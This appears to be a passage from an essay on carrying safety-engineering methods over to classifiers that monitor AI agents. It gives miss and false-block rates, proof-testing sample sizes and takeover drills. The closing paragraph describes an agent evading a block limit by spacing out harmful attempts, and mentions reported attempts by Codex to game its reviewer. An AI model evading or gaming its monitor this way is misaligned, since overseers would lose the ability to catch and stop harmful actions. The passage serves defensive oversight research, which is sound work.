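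Targeted tests are quicker. The developer can recreate the situation that led to the blocks, with variations, and see whether the agent stays within its scope. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in power systems, similarly bases promotion on evidence from rare operating conditions instead of accumulated running hours. At its two highest levels, it also requires drills in which staff withdraw the agent and take over in time. Without practice, people can lose the ability to take over, and the agent's performance data would not show it.

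### How far do plant methods transfer to AI agents?

Some researchers think safety engineering transfers well to AI agents. *A-CPES* treats an agent's autonomy as a setting to be adjusted, like those of protective equipment on a power grid. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) bases its measures for agents on practice in nuclear power, the process industries and other dangerous fields. It argues that a system with known, predictable failures is often preferable to one that fails less often but unpredictably. It also cites the SIL scheme as a way to tie reliability targets to consequences.

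Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also wants AI developers to adopt methods from system safety, but sees limits to them, partly because software doesn't fail at random as hardware can. Khlaaf therefore recommends further techniques, including safety cases, for hazards that arise from interactions between parts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use.

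The sceptical view is right that the formulas don't carry over to classifiers. Testing a valve twice as often halves its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), but a classifier doesn't break down between tests. It misses certain actions every time they occur, so testing it more often measures the miss rate without lowering it.

An agent's monitor also faces demands far more often than most trips do. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor faces 365 demands a year, and if it misses 17% of them, it misses 62. To miss no more than one in ten years, it could fail on at most one in 3,650 demands. Above one demand a year, engineers normally count dangerous failures per hour instead, and *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) warns that using the probability of failure on demand in such cases can lead to over-engineering. Failures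 per hour don't describe a classifier well either, because its misses depend on what the agent attempts, not on how long it has been running. The one advantage of frequent demands is that a developer can collect evidence about the monitor's reliability in weeks, provided someone finds the misses.

That evidence can go out of date overnight. When Yang requested one Anthropic model, another version answered in 50 of 112 batches, usually with no sign except an entry in the log. Different versions of a monitor can behave very differently:

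| Model acting as monitor | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 560 | 76 of 379 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 of 560 | 4 of 379 |

Some of this difference came from how the test presented the actions, since an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 blocked only 6 harmless ones. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 150 actions at the first row's false block rate and about once in 850,000 at the second row's, so a limit that suits one version could be useless for the next.

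Error rates also depend on the kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety classifier, on two sets of violations. The classifier missed 15% of the first set and 46% of the second, which consisted of hostile instructions hidden in material that agents read. Its false block rate stayed at about 10%. At those miss rates, it would block three independent attempts in a row 61% of the time for the first set and 16% for the second.

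Developers should proof-test the monitor after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. They can do this by inserting known dangerous commands into records of ordinary work and counting how many the monitor blocks. If it blocks all of 29 commands, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such commands. If it blocks all of 299, they can be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Each kind of harm needs its own set of test commands. Testing several monitors on the same commands would also show how many misses they share.

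Unlike a falling liquid level, an agent may also adapt to the trigger. With a limit of five blocks in 200 actions, an agent could make one harmful attempt every 100 actions and rarely reach the limit. Training that treats a reversion as a failed task could favour whatever the monitor doesn't flag, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer and cites such attempts as a reason for stopping a run after repeated denials, but it hasn't published how often they occur. Keeping the exact limit from the agent would make it harder to work around. Developers could also review a random sample of allowed actions, because an agent can't avoid that check by spacing out its attempts.
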